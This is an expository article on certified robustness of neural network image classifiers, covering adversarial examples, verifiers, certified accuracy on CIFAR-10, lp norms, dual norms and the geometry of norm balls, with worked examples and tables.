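# Lp-norm balls and certified input regions of neural networks

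## Classifiers, adversarial examples and certificates

A classifier is a function that assigns every input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Neural networks are the usual classifiers for images, but an attacker can often change the class they assign by altering the image very slightly in a carefully chosen way. Research on robustness certification tries to prove that such failures cannot occur. Its standard result is that a network assigns the same class to every input within a certain distance of a given input. These inputs form a ball around the given one.

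### Scores, predictions and margins

A network computes with numbers, so an image must first be converted into a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2021) entry. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky, who documented the dataset in 2009, distributes it in files that list each image's 1,024 red values first, then the 1,024 green, then the 1,024 blue, each row by row. Dividing every value by 255 turns the image into a vector with d = 3072 entries between 0 and 1. One step of brightness is then 1/255, which is why distances in this literature are so often given as 2/255 or 8/255.

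The classifier uses a score function F: R^d → R^K to compute one score, which many papers call a logit, for each of the K classes. The prediction f(x) is the class with the largest score. In the most common design, F alternates between two operations. The first multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, and the second, called a ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero. Both operations are continuous, so F is continuous too. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prediction changes abruptly when the input crosses a decision boundary, where the top two scores are equal. Proofs about robustness therefore mostly deal with the scores.

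The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the largest other score. If c is the predicted class,

m(x) = F_c(x) − max_{j≠c} F_j(x).

Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 4.1 for "cat", 3.5 for "dog" and less for everything else. The prediction is "cat" and the margin is 0.6. A margin of zero means that at least two classes tie for the largest score, so the prediction is not unique. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, assume that there is no tie at the starting input.

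To tell from the margin how far an image is from any image with a different prediction, one also has to know how fast the scores can change as the input changes. A large margin alone is not enough, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction.

### Adversarial examples

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make to an input x that the network f correctly classifies as y. The usual one allows every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is a norm, a measure of vector length, and ε is the attacker's budget. An adversarial example is an allowed x' with f(x') ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong class; otherwise any wrong class will do. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a photograph of a panda that the network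 classifies correctly and a second picture that looks identical to the human eye but gets a different answer.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) showed that gradient descent can alter malicious PDF files, within a maximum distance from the original, so that support vector machines and neural networks fail to detect them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that barely perceptible changes to an image can make deep classifiers mislabel it, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

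Random noise almost never produces adversarial examples, so a network can do well on tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to them. Szegedy and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial change, caused errors on 5% of the images.

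### Attacks search, certificates prove

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, finds the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, takes a small step that way, moves the result back into the ball if it has left it, and repeats. Finding one adversarial example is enough to show that the network is not robust in that ball. If the search fails, the network may be robust there, or the search may have missed an adversarial example. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common inference from "no attack worked" to "no attack exists" as confusing a failed search with a proved universal statement.

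The confusion has practical consequences, as the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues shows. Their plain gradient attack made neural networks look much more robust than support vector machines, mostly because the attack was weak. The network's output was nearly flat around most malicious files, so gradient descent had little slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards typical legitimate files, many more malicious files evaded detection.

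A certificate is a proof that a stated set contains no failure. Let c be the prediction at x, and let m* be the smallest value of the margin F_c(x') − max_{j≠c} F_j(x') over all x' in the ball. If m* is positive, the network predicts c everywhere in the ball. An attack evaluates the margin at individual points, and each value it finds is an upper bound on m*, while a certification method computes a lower bound. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides. A lower bound of 0.1 certifies the ball, and an attack that reaches −0.2 has found a point with a different prediction. If the lower bound is −0.3 and the best attack reaches 0.2, it is still unknown whether the prediction changes anywhere in the ball.

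Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample inside the ball refutes a certificate but not an accuracy figure measured under attack. An accuracy of 70% under attack already means that the network fails on 30% of the inputs, while a certificate rules out any failure inside its ball. The certificate therefore also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay inside the ball, which real attackers may not do.

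### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a radius ε, and tries to prove that the prediction is constant on the ball. It must be sound, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines to mean that every property the algorithm reports as true is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "unknown" for every query is sound.

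A complete verifier answers every query, either by proving that the prediction is constant or by giving a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the network is robust. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains the difference in terms of the margin. A complete verifier computes the minimum margin exactly, while an incomplete one computes a lower bound, which takes less computation but can be negative even when the true minimum is positive. *FAME* (2026) uses the terms of testing, describing soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives.

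People use incomplete verifiers because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from ReLUs that pass their input through in some parts of the ball and return zero in others. With s of these undecided ReLUs, the network can split the ball into as many as 2^s pieces, each with its own linear formula. That is more than a billion pieces when s is 30.

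A complete verifier is only guaranteed to decide every query if it has unlimited time. In practice people run complete verifiers with a time limit, so they sometimes return "unknown". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used a limit of 45 seconds per query, and between 1% and 5% of cases timed out, depending on the dataset.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

One can also ask how large ε can be before the prediction changes. The robustness radius of an input is the distance to the nearest point at which its predicted class no longer has the strictly largest score. A certified radius is a proved lower bound on that distance. If a method certifies a radius of 0.5 and an attack changes the prediction at distance 0.9, the robustness radius is between 0.5 and 0.9. Brau and colleagues remark that one could use a complete verifier to approximate the robustness radius by bisection,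 repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining interval and keeping the half that must contain the radius. Ten calls shrink the interval about a thousandfold, but each call requires solving an instance of the hard verification problem.

Radii belong to single inputs. To compare whole networks, researchers fix ε and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves the prediction constant within ε. This share can never exceed the true robust accuracy, which in turn can never exceed the accuracy under any particular attack. (One family of methods, randomized smoothing, has to estimate its predictions from random samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) therefore reports an "approximate" certified accuracy, whose guarantees hold with high probability.)

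Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured all of these quantities except the true one on CIFAR-10. ε limits the change to each of the 3,072 entries separately, and AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. AD-CERT is their training method, and CC-DIST is De Palma's, which they reran in the same set-up. Both methods train a network to be easy to verify, with help from a "teacher" network trained only on attacked images.

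| Network | ε | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CC-DIST | 2/255 | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| CC-DIST | 8/255 | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |

At 2/255, the true robust accuracy lies between 65.20% and 68.38% for the AD-CERT network and between 59.80% and 69.97% for CC-DIST. The second interval contains the first, so either network could be the more robust one, although a verifier can prove a higher robust accuracy for AD-CERT. Provability also comes with lower accuracy on clean images, which the teacher classifies far better than either network, by almost twenty points at the larger radius.

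### Constant, correct, robust, certifiable

A certificate proves that the prediction is constant throughout the ball, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if a network confidently misclassifies a truck as a ship, a certificate at that image guarantees the same mistake throughout the ball. In the extreme case, a network ignores its input and always predicts "cat". Its prediction is trivially constant on every ball, and its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images is 10% at every radius, because a tenth of them are cats. Because a constant prediction can be wrong, certified accuracy counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly, and measuring it requires labelled test data. In use, when the label is unknown, a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable.

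Robustness and certifiability are also separate properties. The teacher networks in the table still classify 72% and 42% of the images correctly under strong attacks, but the verifier proved almost nothing about these networks. De Palma also reports that verifiers generally fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. The "about 0" figure is uncertain, because Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and got no proof for any of them. A verifier that could certify a fifth of all images would still fail on all ten about one time in ten. Li and colleagues note that complete verification has certified high robustness for small networks with strong empirical defences. Whether a network counts as certifiable depends on the verifier and the time allowed, so the same network may become certifiable as these improve.

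The reverse case is a linear classifier with small margins, where every score is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Hein and Andriushchenko give its exact robustness radius, which is the smallest ratio, over all rival classes, of the gap in scores to the size of the difference in weights. The class with the smallest ratio need not be the runner-up in score. This certificate takes almost no computation and equals the true radius, but that radius can be tiny. Suppose there are two classes, their weights differ by 0.1 at each of the 3,072 entries, and the margin is 0.6. An attacker who moves every entry by δ in the unfavourable direction lowers the margin by 3072 × 0.1 × δ, or about 307δ. The margin reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.002, which is half of one brightness step, so the classifier is not robust at 2/255.

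## The lp norms and the infinity norm

The attacker in the last example defeated the linear classifier by moving all 3,072 entries of an image by about 0.002. Whether this change is small depends on how one measures it. Each entry moves by at most half a brightness step, but the movements add up to 6, the same total as turning two black pixels white. The largest movement and the total are the sizes of the change in two different norms, so a robustness radius is meaningful only if its norm is specified.

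### Definitions

A norm assigns a length ‖x‖ to every vector x. Higham (2021), in *What Is a Vector Norm?*, lists three conditions that it must meet:

- Nonnegativity: ‖x‖ ≥ 0, and only the zero vector has length 0.
- Homogeneity: ‖αx‖ = |α| ‖x‖ for every number α.
- The triangle inequality: ‖x + y‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ for all vectors x and y.

The distance between two inputs x and x' is then ‖x' − x‖. Homogeneity means that doubling every entry of a change to an image doubles the size of the change. By the triangle inequality, the combined size of two successive changes is at most the sum of their sizes.

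The lp norms are a family with one member for every number p ≥ 1:

‖x‖_p = (|x_1|^p + |x_2|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p).

The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. It is also called the Manhattan norm because it gives the distance a taxi drives on a grid of streets. The l2 norm is straight-line length. The infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, max|x_i|.

For the vector (−3, −4), the l1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7, the l2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the infinity norm is 4. The norms for other values of p lie in between and approach 4 as p grows:

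| p | lp norm of (−3, −4) | 2^(1/p) × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.657 |
| 3 | 4.498 | 5.040 |
| 4 | 4.285 | 4.757 |
| 10 | 4.022 | 4.287 |
| infinity | 4 | 4 |

### Why the lp norms tend to the infinity norm

The last column of the table is an upper bound, and it leads to a short proof that the same thing happens for every vector. Let M be the largest absolute entry of x. In the sum |x_1|^p + … + |x_d|^p, one term equals M^p and no term is negative, so the sum is at least M^p. None of the d terms exceeds M^p, so the sum is at most d · M^p. Taking p-th roots gives

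max|x_i| ≤ ‖x‖_p ≤ d^(1/p) · max|x_i|.

Semmes states both bounds in his 2004 lecture notes, *Potpourri, 2*. As p grows with d fixed, 1/p tends to 0, so d^(1/p) tends to 1. Both bounds therefore tend to max|x_i|, and so does the lp norm between them.

For a vector with many entries, the lp norm is guaranteed to be close to the infinity norm only when p is large. For d = 3072, the factor d^(1/p) is still 2.23 at p = 10, and it falls to 1.08 only at p = 100. A vector whose entries all have the same absolute value reaches the upper bound of d^(1/p) times the infinity norm exactly, so the l10 norm of the attacker's change is 2.23 times its infinity norm.

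A program that computes such norms directly can return zero for a nonzero vector. For example, if every entry changes by 2/255, evaluating the l200 norm requires first computing (2/255)^200, which is so far below the smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic that the program rounds it to zero. Higham avoids this by dividing the vector by its largest absolute entry, computing the norm, and multiplying the result by that absolute entry.

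### Below p = 1, and the count of changed entries

The formula for ‖x‖_p still produces a number when p is between 0 and 1, but the triangle inequality fails. Take p = 1/2 in two dimensions, where the formula becomes (√|x_1| + √|x_2|)². The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1. Their sum (1, 1) has length (1 + 1)² = 4, which is more than 1 + 1 = 2. The same two vectors violate the inequality for every p between 0 and 1, since their sum has length 2^(1/p), which is greater than 2.

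*Terence Tao's "An Epsilon of Room" Chapter 3 Exercises*, a set of worked solutions, derives a weaker triangle inequality with an extra factor of 2^(1/p − 1) on the right-hand side. For p = 1/2 the factor is 2, and the two sides are equal in the example above. Losing the original triangle inequality also changes the shape of the ball. Semmes notes that a length that meets the other two conditions satisfies the triangle inequality exactly when its unit ball is convex, meaning that the ball contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For p = 1/2, the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) between the two example vectors has length 2, so it lies outside the unit ball that contains them both.

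Many papers also use an "l0 norm", written ‖x‖_0, for the number of non-zero entries of x. For a change to an image, this is the number of entries that changed. It is zero only for the zero vector, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, because an entry of x + y can be non-zero only if that entry of x or of y is. But it is not homogeneous, so it is not a true norm. Doubling (−3, −4) gives (−6, −8), but the count stays at 2. Similarly, changing one entry by a single brightness step counts the same as changing it from 0 to 255.

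The number of non-zero entries is not the p = 0 case of the formula either, as Higham points out. The exponent 1/p would require dividing by zero. As p shrinks towards zero, the sum of the p-th powers tends to the number of non-zero entries, but its p-th root grows without limit if there are at least two of them. Limiting only the number of changed entries also does little to restrain an attacker. If entries can take any value, an attacker can give a linear score any value by changing a single entry with a non-zero weight.

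### Hölder's inequality and dual norms

Suppose a linear score w·x + b has weights w, where w·x stands for w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits this change in terms of the size of δ:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The exponent q is 2 when p is 2, and 3/2 when p is 3. With the convention 1/∞ = 0, q is infinity when p is 1, and 1 when p is infinity. The inequality is easy to see in these last two cases. When p is 1, for example, each term w_iδ_i is at most max|w_i| times |δ_i| in absolute value, so the absolute value of their sum is at most max|w_i| times the l1 norm of δ.

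For p strictly between 1 and infinity, Semmes starts from the inequality ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q, which holds for all non-negative a and b. First suppose that ‖δ‖_p = 1 and ‖w‖_q = 1. Setting a = |δ_i| and b = |w_i| and summing over all entries gives |w·δ| ≤ 1/p + 1/q = 1, as required. For any other non-zero vectors, dividing δ by ‖δ‖_p and w by ‖w‖_q reduces the problem to this case, and multiplying the resulting bound by both norms gives the general result.

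Hölder's inequality also supplies the missing proof that the lp norms satisfy the triangle inequality. For p = 1 and for the infinity norm, this follows from |x_i + y_i| ≤ |x_i| + |y_i|. Otherwise one multiplies that inequality by |x_i + y_i|^(p−1), adds over all entries and applies Hölder's inequality to each of the two sums on the right. The result is

‖x + y‖_p^p ≤ (‖x‖_p + ‖y‖_p) · ‖x + y‖_p^(p−1),

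and dividing by the last factor leaves the triangle inequality.

The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has length at most 1. When length is measured in the lp norm, Hölder's inequality shows that the dual norm is at most ‖w‖_q, and it equals ‖w‖_q because some δ always reaches this bound. If δ can have length up to ε, the largest value is ε‖w‖_q. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the fact that an attacker can make w·δ take any value from −ε‖w‖_q to ε‖w‖_q.

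The lowest score in the ball of radius ε around x is therefore w·x + b − ε‖w‖_q. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves a slightly more general version, in which a non-decreasing function is applied to the linear score, such as the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Applying this function does not alter the worst change to the input.

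### The distance to a hyperplane

The margin between two classes of a linear classifier is itself a linear function w·x + b, with w the difference between their weights. The points where it equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The robustness radius of x is its distance to this hyperplane:

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) proves a formula of this kind in two steps. The first step shows that no point of the hyperplane is closer to x than the formula's distance. If x + δ lies on the hyperplane, then w·x + w·δ + b = 0, so |w·δ| = |w·x + b|. Hölder's inequality gives |w·x + b| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and therefore ‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. The second step shows that some point is exactly this far away, because Hölder's inequality is an equality for some δ of this length,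 and the sign of δ can be chosen so that x + δ lies on the hyperplane.

One can also picture a ball around x that grows until it touches the hyperplane. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove the infinity-norm case this way in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. In this norm the ball is a cube, and its first contact with the hyperplane always includes a corner.

The formula predates research on adversarial examples. According to *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* (Audet, Hansen and colleagues, 2004), it was already known in other settings when Mangasarian apparently became the first to use it for linear classification, in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997). Mangasarian wanted the plane with the smallest total distance to the misclassified points. Fixing the dual norm of w at 1 removes the denominator from the distance formula. For the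 l1 distance in n dimensions, the allowed vectors w then form the surface of a cube with 2n faces, and the problem can be solved with 2n linear programs. For every other p, a related decision problem is NP-complete.

The same formula gives the ratio in Hein and Andriushchenko's exact radius for several classes, where the "size of the difference in weights" is its dual norm.

### The worst perturbation

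Suppose the margin is positive and the attacker has a budget of ε. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the change that lowers the margin most is

δ_i = −ε · sgn(w_i) · |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1),

where sgn(w_i) is 1 for a positive weight, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for the nearest point on the hyperplane and credits it to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. Substituting it into w·δ gives −ε‖w‖_q, the lowest value that Hölder's inequality allows.

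For p = 2 the formula reduces to δ = −εw/‖w‖_2. The attacker moves the input at a right angle to the hyperplane, changing each entry in proportion to its weight.

The infinity norm limits each entry separately. Entry i can move by up to ε in either direction, and it contributes w_iδ_i to the change in margin. This contribution is lowest, at −ε|w_i|, when the attacker moves the entry the full distance ε against the sign of its weight. Moving one entry less would not let another move further, so the attacker moves every entry with a nonzero weight by ε, however small the weight. Entries with weight zero can move by any amount within the limit. The lowest possible total change in margin is therefore −ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|), or −ε times the l1 norm of w.

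An l1 bound, by contrast, limits the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. Changing entry i by an amount t lowers the margin by at most |w_i|t, so the attacker does best to put the whole change into an entry with the largest absolute weight. If several entries tie for the largest, the attacker can divide the change among them in any way.

Deep networks show a similar pattern. Franceschi and colleagues computed adversarial changes for VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, and found that they were concentrated on a few pixels for p near 1 and spread over all pixels for large p.

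### A worked example

Let the margin be m(x) = 1 − 3x_1 − 4x_2 and start at the origin, where it equals 1. The weights are (−3, −4), whose norms are already in the table above. Dividing the margin by each dual norm gives the distances:

| Distance measured in | Dual norm of the weights | Distance to zero margin | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 (infinity norm) | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, 0.25) |
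| l2 | 5 (l2 norm) | 1/5 = 0.2 | (0.12, 0.16) |
| infinity norm | 7 (l1 norm) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (1/7, 1/7) |

All three points lie on the line 3x_1 + 4x_2 = 1. Both weights are negative, so the attacker increases both coordinates, except under the l1 norm, where the whole budget goes to x_2 because its weight is larger in absolute value.

Each point is the nearest only in its own norm. The l2 solution (0.12, 0.16) has an l1 norm of 0.28, above the minimum of 0.25, and an infinity norm of 0.16, above the minimum of 1/7. The l1 norm assigns a larger length than the other two norms do to any change that affects more than one entry, so the larger l1 distance does not mean that the classifier resists l1 attacks better.

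### Many entries

In two dimensions, the three distances differ by less than a factor of two. In the image example, which has 3,072 weights of 0.1 and a margin of 0.6, the distance is 6 in the l1 norm, about 0.108 in the l2 norm and about 0.002 in the infinity norm.

A change that is small in the infinity norm can alter a classifier's output because thousands of tiny effects add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed that moving every input entry by ε, each in the direction that raises a linear score, changes the score by ε times the average absolute weight times the number of entries. The change therefore grows in proportion to the number of entries if the average absolute weight stays the same. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to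 1, in the direction that most hurt the classifier raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the linear function's weights with the gradient of the training loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input entry. Their "fast gradient sign method" moves every entry by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. They took such results as evidence that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. But the sign vector is the exact worst case only for a linear function, so on a network the method can find misclassified inputs but can't prove that there are none.

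The same calculation shows why random noise has so little effect. If each of the 3,072 entries moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically changes by about 5.5ε. Choosing every sign to reduce the margin changes it by 307ε, about 55 times as much. Franceschi and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, the size of the uniform noise needed to change a linear classifier's prediction with a fixed small probability exceeds the lp distance by a factor of d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖_2. In the infinity norm, this factor is also about 55 when all the weights are equal, but it is 1 when only one entry has a non-zero weight, because no effects can cancel.

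## Norm balls: shape, size and how one fits inside another

A certificate with radius r in the lp norm covers only the lp ball of that radius. Balls with the same radius in different norms differ greatly in shape and size, so a radius proved in one norm may imply only a very small radius in another.

### Three shapes

In two dimensions, the l2 ball of radius r is a disc. The infinity-norm ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, because each coordinate can change by up to r independently. The l1 ball is also a square, but its corners lie on the axes through its center, because the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most r. In three dimensions, the l2 ball is an ordinary ball, the infinity-norm ball is a cube and the l1 ball is an octahedron.

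Mathematicians call the infinity-norm ball a cube in any dimension and the l1 ball a cross-polytope. A cube in d dimensions has 2d flat faces and 2^d corners, and at each corner every entry has changed by r. A cross-polytope has 2^d faces and 2d corners, and at each corner a single entry has changed by r (*An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope*, 2016). Around a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, the l1 ball has 6,144 corners and the cube has about 10^925.

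A linear function on a shape with flat faces always reaches its minimum at a corner, though it may also reach it at other points. This is why the l1 attacker on a linear classifier can put the whole budget into one entry, while the infinity-norm attacker moves every entry by the full amount. The l2 ball has no corners, and every point on its surface is the worst case for some choice of weights.

All three balls are convex. Suppose u and v are two changes of length at most r, and t is a number between 0 and 1. The point tu + (1 − t)v then lies on the segment between them, and the triangle inequality together with homogeneity gives

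‖tu + (1 − t)v‖ ≤ t‖u‖ + (1 − t)‖v‖ ≤ r.

The whole segment therefore stays inside the ball. The argument works for every norm, and so for every p ≥ 1. *Geometry of ℓ_p^n-balls* (Prochno, Thäle and Turchi, 2018) notes that the ball is convex only for these p. For p = 1/2 in two dimensions, the ball is a four-pointed star whose sides curve inwards.

### Volume

A formula that Kabluchko, Marynych and Prochno (2026), in *Intrinsic volumes of ℓ_p-balls and a continuum of Maxwell–Poincaré–Borel laws*, trace back to Dirichlet gives the volume of an lp ball with radius 1:

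(2Γ(1 + 1/p))^d / Γ(1 + d/p).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n. The formula reduces to 2^d/d! for the l1 ball and to π^(d/2)/Γ(1 + d/2) for the l2 ball. As p grows, it tends to 2^d, the volume of the cube.

| Ball of radius 1 | Volume for d = 2 | Volume for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 | 0.00028 |
| l2 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
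| infinity norm | 4 | 1,024 |

The cube has twice the volume of the l1 ball in two dimensions and 10! (more than 3.6 million) times the volume in ten dimensions.

Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, explains why the formula for the volume of the l1 ball contains a factorial. The coordinate planes cut the ball into 2^d identical pieces, one for each combination of signs. Each piece is a cone of height 1 whose base is the corresponding piece in one dimension fewer. The volume of a cone is its height times the volume of its base, divided by the dimension. The pieces therefore have length 1 in one dimension, area 1/2 in two, volume 1/6 in three, and volume 1/d! in d dimensions.

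In high dimensions, most of a norm ball's volume lies near its surface, which is also hard to see from pictures in two or three dimensions. Shrinking any norm ball by a factor of 0.999 multiplies its volume by 0.999^d, which is about 0.046 for d = 3072, so about 95% of the volume is in the outermost thousandth of the radius. As Ball shows, the volume of a cube tends to lie towards its corners, which are √d times as far from the centre as the middles of its faces. In the cube of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, the middle of a face is at l2 distance 0.03 from the image, a corner is at 1.74, and a random point is typically at about 1.

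Volume is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, compared the l1 ball of radius 2 with the infinity-norm ball of radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The l1 ball lies inside the cube except for the tips at its 6,144 corners, which contain less than 2% of its volume. Yet when Croce and Hein attacked an ordinarily trained network within the l1 ball, all the adversarial examples they found were in those tips, as the linear case would suggest. None of their infinity-norm adversarial examples lay inside the l1 ball.

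### The largest ball inside another

Suppose a verifier has certified an lp ball of radius r, but the attacker's budget is measured in the lq norm. The certificate still applies to any lq ball that fits inside the certified one. The radius of the largest such ball depends on whether q is smaller or larger than p.

If q is smaller than p, the largest lq ball that fits inside an lp ball of radius r also has radius r. If ‖x‖_q = 1, no entry of x exceeds 1 in absolute value, so |x_i|^p ≤ |x_i|^q for every i, and |x_1|^p + … + |x_d|^p is at most 1. Hence ‖x‖_p ≤ 1, and by homogeneity ‖x‖_p ≤ ‖x‖_q for every vector x, so the lq ball of radius r fits. No larger lq ball fits, because a vector with a single non-zero entry has the same length in both norms.

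If q is larger than p, the largest lq ball inside has radius

d^(1/q − 1/p) · r,

which is smaller than r. The proof applies Hölder's inequality to the vector with entries |x_i|^p and the vector of ones, using the exponent q/p for the former. This gives

|x_1|^p + … + |x_d|^p ≤ d^(1 − p/q) · ‖x‖_q^p,

and taking p-th roots gives ‖x‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖x‖_q. The two sides are equal when all entries have the same absolute value, so this radius is also the best possible.

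With d = 3072, the l2 norm of a vector can be up to √3072 ≈ 55.4 times its infinity norm. An infinity-norm ball of radius 8/255 therefore extends to an l2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 from its center, so an l2 certificate needs at least that radius to cover it. The largest infinity-norm ball that fits inside an l2 ball of radius 0.5 has radius 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Randomized smoothing usually certifies l2 balls, so converting its radii to the infinity norm divides them by 55.4.

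The next table does the same for three balls that researchers often use on CIFAR-10. Each row gives the largest balls that fit inside the certified one.

| Certified ball | Largest l1 ball | Largest l2 ball | Largest infinity-norm ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, radius 12 | 12 | 0.217 | 1.0/255 |
| l2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| infinity norm, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

None of the three certified balls contains another. A proof for one of them therefore leaves part of each of the others uncovered.

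Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state both cases as one rule: an lp certificate of radius r may not rule out lq attacks larger than min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r. They warn that certifying against one norm when the attacker uses another can create an unfounded sense of security.

A better conversion would need more information about the classifier, because an l2 certificate alone doesn't determine how much smaller the l∞ radius is. For the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, it is smaller by the full factor of 55.4. A linear classifier with a single non-zero weight has the same radius in every lp norm.

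Training for provable robustness in one norm often yields no proofs in the others. Croce and Hein tested a network trained with an earlier method for infinity-norm certification on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. On the first 1,000 test images, its certified accuracy was 95.6% for the infinity-norm ball of radius 0.1, but zero for both the l2 ball of radius 0.3 and the l1 ball of radius 1. Attacks in these two balls succeeded on fewer than 4% of the images, so the network was probably robust on most images in both balls, but the verifier could not prove it. Converting the infinity-norm certificates by the rule above gives only radius 0.1 in the l2 and l1 norms.

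### Guarantees in two norms at once

Suppose a classifier's prediction is constant in both the l1 ball of radius ε₁ and the infinity-norm ball of radius ε∞ around the same input. If ε₁ is at most ε∞, the cube contains the l1 ball, and if ε₁ is at least d · ε∞, the l1 ball contains the cube. Between these values, each ball contains points outside the other, and their union looks like a cube with a spike through the middle of every face.

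Croce and Hein calculated the largest lp ball that fits inside this union by looking for the nearest point outside it. To leave the cube, at least one entry must change by more than ε∞. To leave the l1 ball, the changes must add up to more than ε₁. The shortest way to reach both limits is to change one entry by ε∞ and to spread the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the other d − 1 entries. Spreading it evenly is best because, among vectors with a given l1 norm, those with equal absolute entries have the smallest lp norm. The radius is therefore

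(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

For MNIST, with d = 784, ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, the l2 radius is

√(0.1² + 0.9²/783) ≈ 0.105.

The infinity-norm guarantee alone gives 0.1, so the l1 guarantee adds almost nothing. The nearest point outside both balls differs from the input by 0.1 in one pixel and by about 0.001 in each of the other 783.

For some classifiers, the two guarantees together imply much more. Suppose the classifier is affine, meaning that every score is a linear function plus a constant. The prediction is then constant on the convex hull of the two balls as well. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and it consists of all weighted averages of points in the set. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the largest lp ball inside the hull has radius

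ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. In the MNIST example, ε₁/ε∞ is exactly 10, so α = 0 and the l2 radius is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316. This is three times the radius for the union.

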